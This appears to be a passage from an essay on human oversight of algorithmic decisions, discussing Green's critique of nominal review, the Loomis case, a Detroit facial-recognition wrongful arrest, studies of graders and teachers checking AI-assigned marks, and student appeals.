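4. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.
5. The algorithm's faults therefore continue to harm people.
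6. Meanwhile, the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and gives officials someone to blame.
7. Oversight policies therefore help to legitimise flawed algorithms without correcting them.

The fourth premise broadly fits the evidence on overrides, with exceptions. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and about a tenth of the bail judges in one city did better than the algorithm. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result. His conclusion requires only that a government can't assume its reviewers will succeed, so it can hold even if some of them do.

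The sixth premise depends more on examples than on measurement. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that it can improve sentencing only by changing some. The court could reply that the score may affect sentences in other cases even though it did not affect Loomis's. But the score's errors would matter in those cases too, so the court's reassurance would not apply to them.

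Another of his examples is Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers but called it merely a second opinion when people raised concerns. An agency that argues this way can take credit for the algorithm's successes and blame its staff for the failures.

Green instead proposes institutional oversight, which would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be prohibited however accurate the system was. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision requires little discretion and the algorithm is well tested, the algorithm could largely make the decision. If the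 decision requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In cases between these, people should decide without the algorithm unless research shows that it improves their decisions.

If the plan involves human review, the agency would also have to show that the review works by testing it first with ordinary people and then with the professionals who will do it. The agency would publish its case and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. For example, a state that wanted to score school essays automatically would have to measure how many wrong scores its graders catch before promising parents that human review would catch errors.

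Sterz and colleagues warn against rejecting human oversight altogether because of its flaws. They read the evidence as mixed and argue that people need to define effective oversight to debate it productively. Green would also keep human review where evidence supports it, so the two positions differ mainly on what should happen while that evidence is missing.

A more serious difficulty is that if human judges are less accurate than an available algorithm, as most of the bail judges were, a long approval process prolongs their errors. Green replies that governments that reject an algorithm can still make other reforms. The approval process could itself become a formality if an agency wrote hundreds of pages that few people read.

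### A wrongful arrest and the blame for it

Green describes one failure in which people could have overruled an automated system. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect. Such systems are scorers in the broad sense, since they rate how similar two faces are. The match was clearly wrong, and according to Green the police had no other basis for the arrest. It was the first known case of its kind in the United States.

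Representatives of the three companies that had helped produce the system all blamed the officers for following an improper procedure. On national television in 2021, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. By then the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and according to police data, officers used it almost exclusively on Black suspects.

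At that error rate, better reviewers would not have been enough. Out of 100 matches, only 4 would be right. An investigator who rejected 90 percent of the wrong matches and none of the right ones would still pass on about 10 wrong matches along with the 4 right ones. About seven in ten of the people she named would be the wrong person, so nobody should use the system's matches as grounds for an arrest, even after her review.

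Green holds the police leadership and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to use a poorly tested system that was known to be inaccurate on Black faces. He cites Elish (2019) for the wider pattern, in which operators take the blame for breakdowns in technical systems although people with more power shaped the conditions that caused them. But the officers were also at fault because, unlike the grader with thirty seconds, they could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest. In Sterz and colleagues' account, several people can be responsible for the same harm, so the officers' responsibility doesn't excuse the police leadership.

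Reviewers may also sense when their role is only nominal. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people supervised a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These feelings don't settle who was to blame, but a school that gives its graders no real choice can hardly expect them to feel responsible for the grades.

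### Teachers and graders supervising AI

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study much like the thirty-second review. Twelve people with grading experience in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check the marks that OpenAI's o4-mini had given to 82 short answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer.

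Most graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found they couldn't finish this way, and several felt frustrated or useless. Afterwards they proposed checking only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, or those where a point or two decided whether a student failed. They also considered checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun, which would make the work more pleasant but wouldn't direct their attention to the most likely errors.

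Some also worried more about marks that were too low than too high. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away. Another focused on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and enjoyed the task more. If many reviewers feel this way, they will correct harsh marks and leave generous ones, so the average grade will rise even if the AI's errors were evenly balanced.

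When participants designed a better interface, two of the four groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer because they encourage people to regrade everything. This design suits an overseer whose job is to look for patterns of error, but a school that used it could no longer claim that someone had approved each grade. Faas and colleagues didn't report how many wrong marks people caught, so the workshops show how graders approach the task under time pressure but not how well they do it.

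Teachers in real classrooms have more time and know their students. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 teachers in Washington State tried an AI grading platform in 33 classrooms, where students submitted 936 pieces of work. The AI typically graded over 90 percent of the submissions, and teachers could then review its feedback and return their own.

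The teachers liked the AI's written comments more than its scores. One found that the AI had marked some students out of 20 on a 10-point assignment. Another complained that it deducted points for things not in the rubric. A teacher might notice the first error at a glance, but catching the second requires comparing the deduction with the rubric and the student's work.

The comments saved time only if they were what the teacher would have written. "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway," said one mathematics teacher. Of the 13 teachers who returned a survey, about 42 percent found the feedback vague, unhelpful or wrong. An English teacher's students liked the prospect of getting grades sooner than the usual two or three weeks, but that advantage shrinks if the teacher rewrites the comments.

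Tian and colleagues conclude that teachers kept control over the results. The interviews support this for the teachers who described editing comments and making the final decision on grades. But the teachers were volunteers, the evidence comes partly from their own reports, and the study doesn't report how many scores teachers changed or how many of those changes were right. The pilot lasted only seven weeks, two of them spent grading, and teachers might check less carefully after a year of mostly acceptable scores.

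### Appeals by the people scored

Students did some of the checking themselves. One English teacher's students asked whether their grades were accurate because the AI's comments were so positive when the scores were low. They knew their own essays and noticed a contradiction that a hurried reviewer might miss. In another class, every student objected to having the AI grade all their work because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions.

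*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that research on oversight focuses too much on the professional who uses the system, and should also examine whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. An appeal gives a student some of this power if whoever hears it can change the grade and has time to read the essay.

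Appeals are a poor substitute for review because the people affected have to start them. Suppose the judge scores 30 essays too low and 30 too high in a class of 300. Students are unlikely to appeal a score that is too high. If half of the students whose scores are too low appeal and all of them succeed, the school corrects 15 of the 60 errors. The other half may be the students who are least confident or least familiar with the rules. Green makes the same objection to the GDPR's right to human intervention, which helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and only after a decision has harmed them.

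The school can reduce this problem by treating a successful appeal as evidence about the scorer. If a student shows that the scorer took off a point for something that isn't in the rubric, changing her grade overrides only that one score. Someone should also search the other essays for the same deduction and correct those grades, including those of students who never complained. A teacher can do this for her own class. If a company produces the scores, she may be able to change her student's grade but not to see the other essays or have them rescored, so the exam board needs the power to do both and needs to use it.
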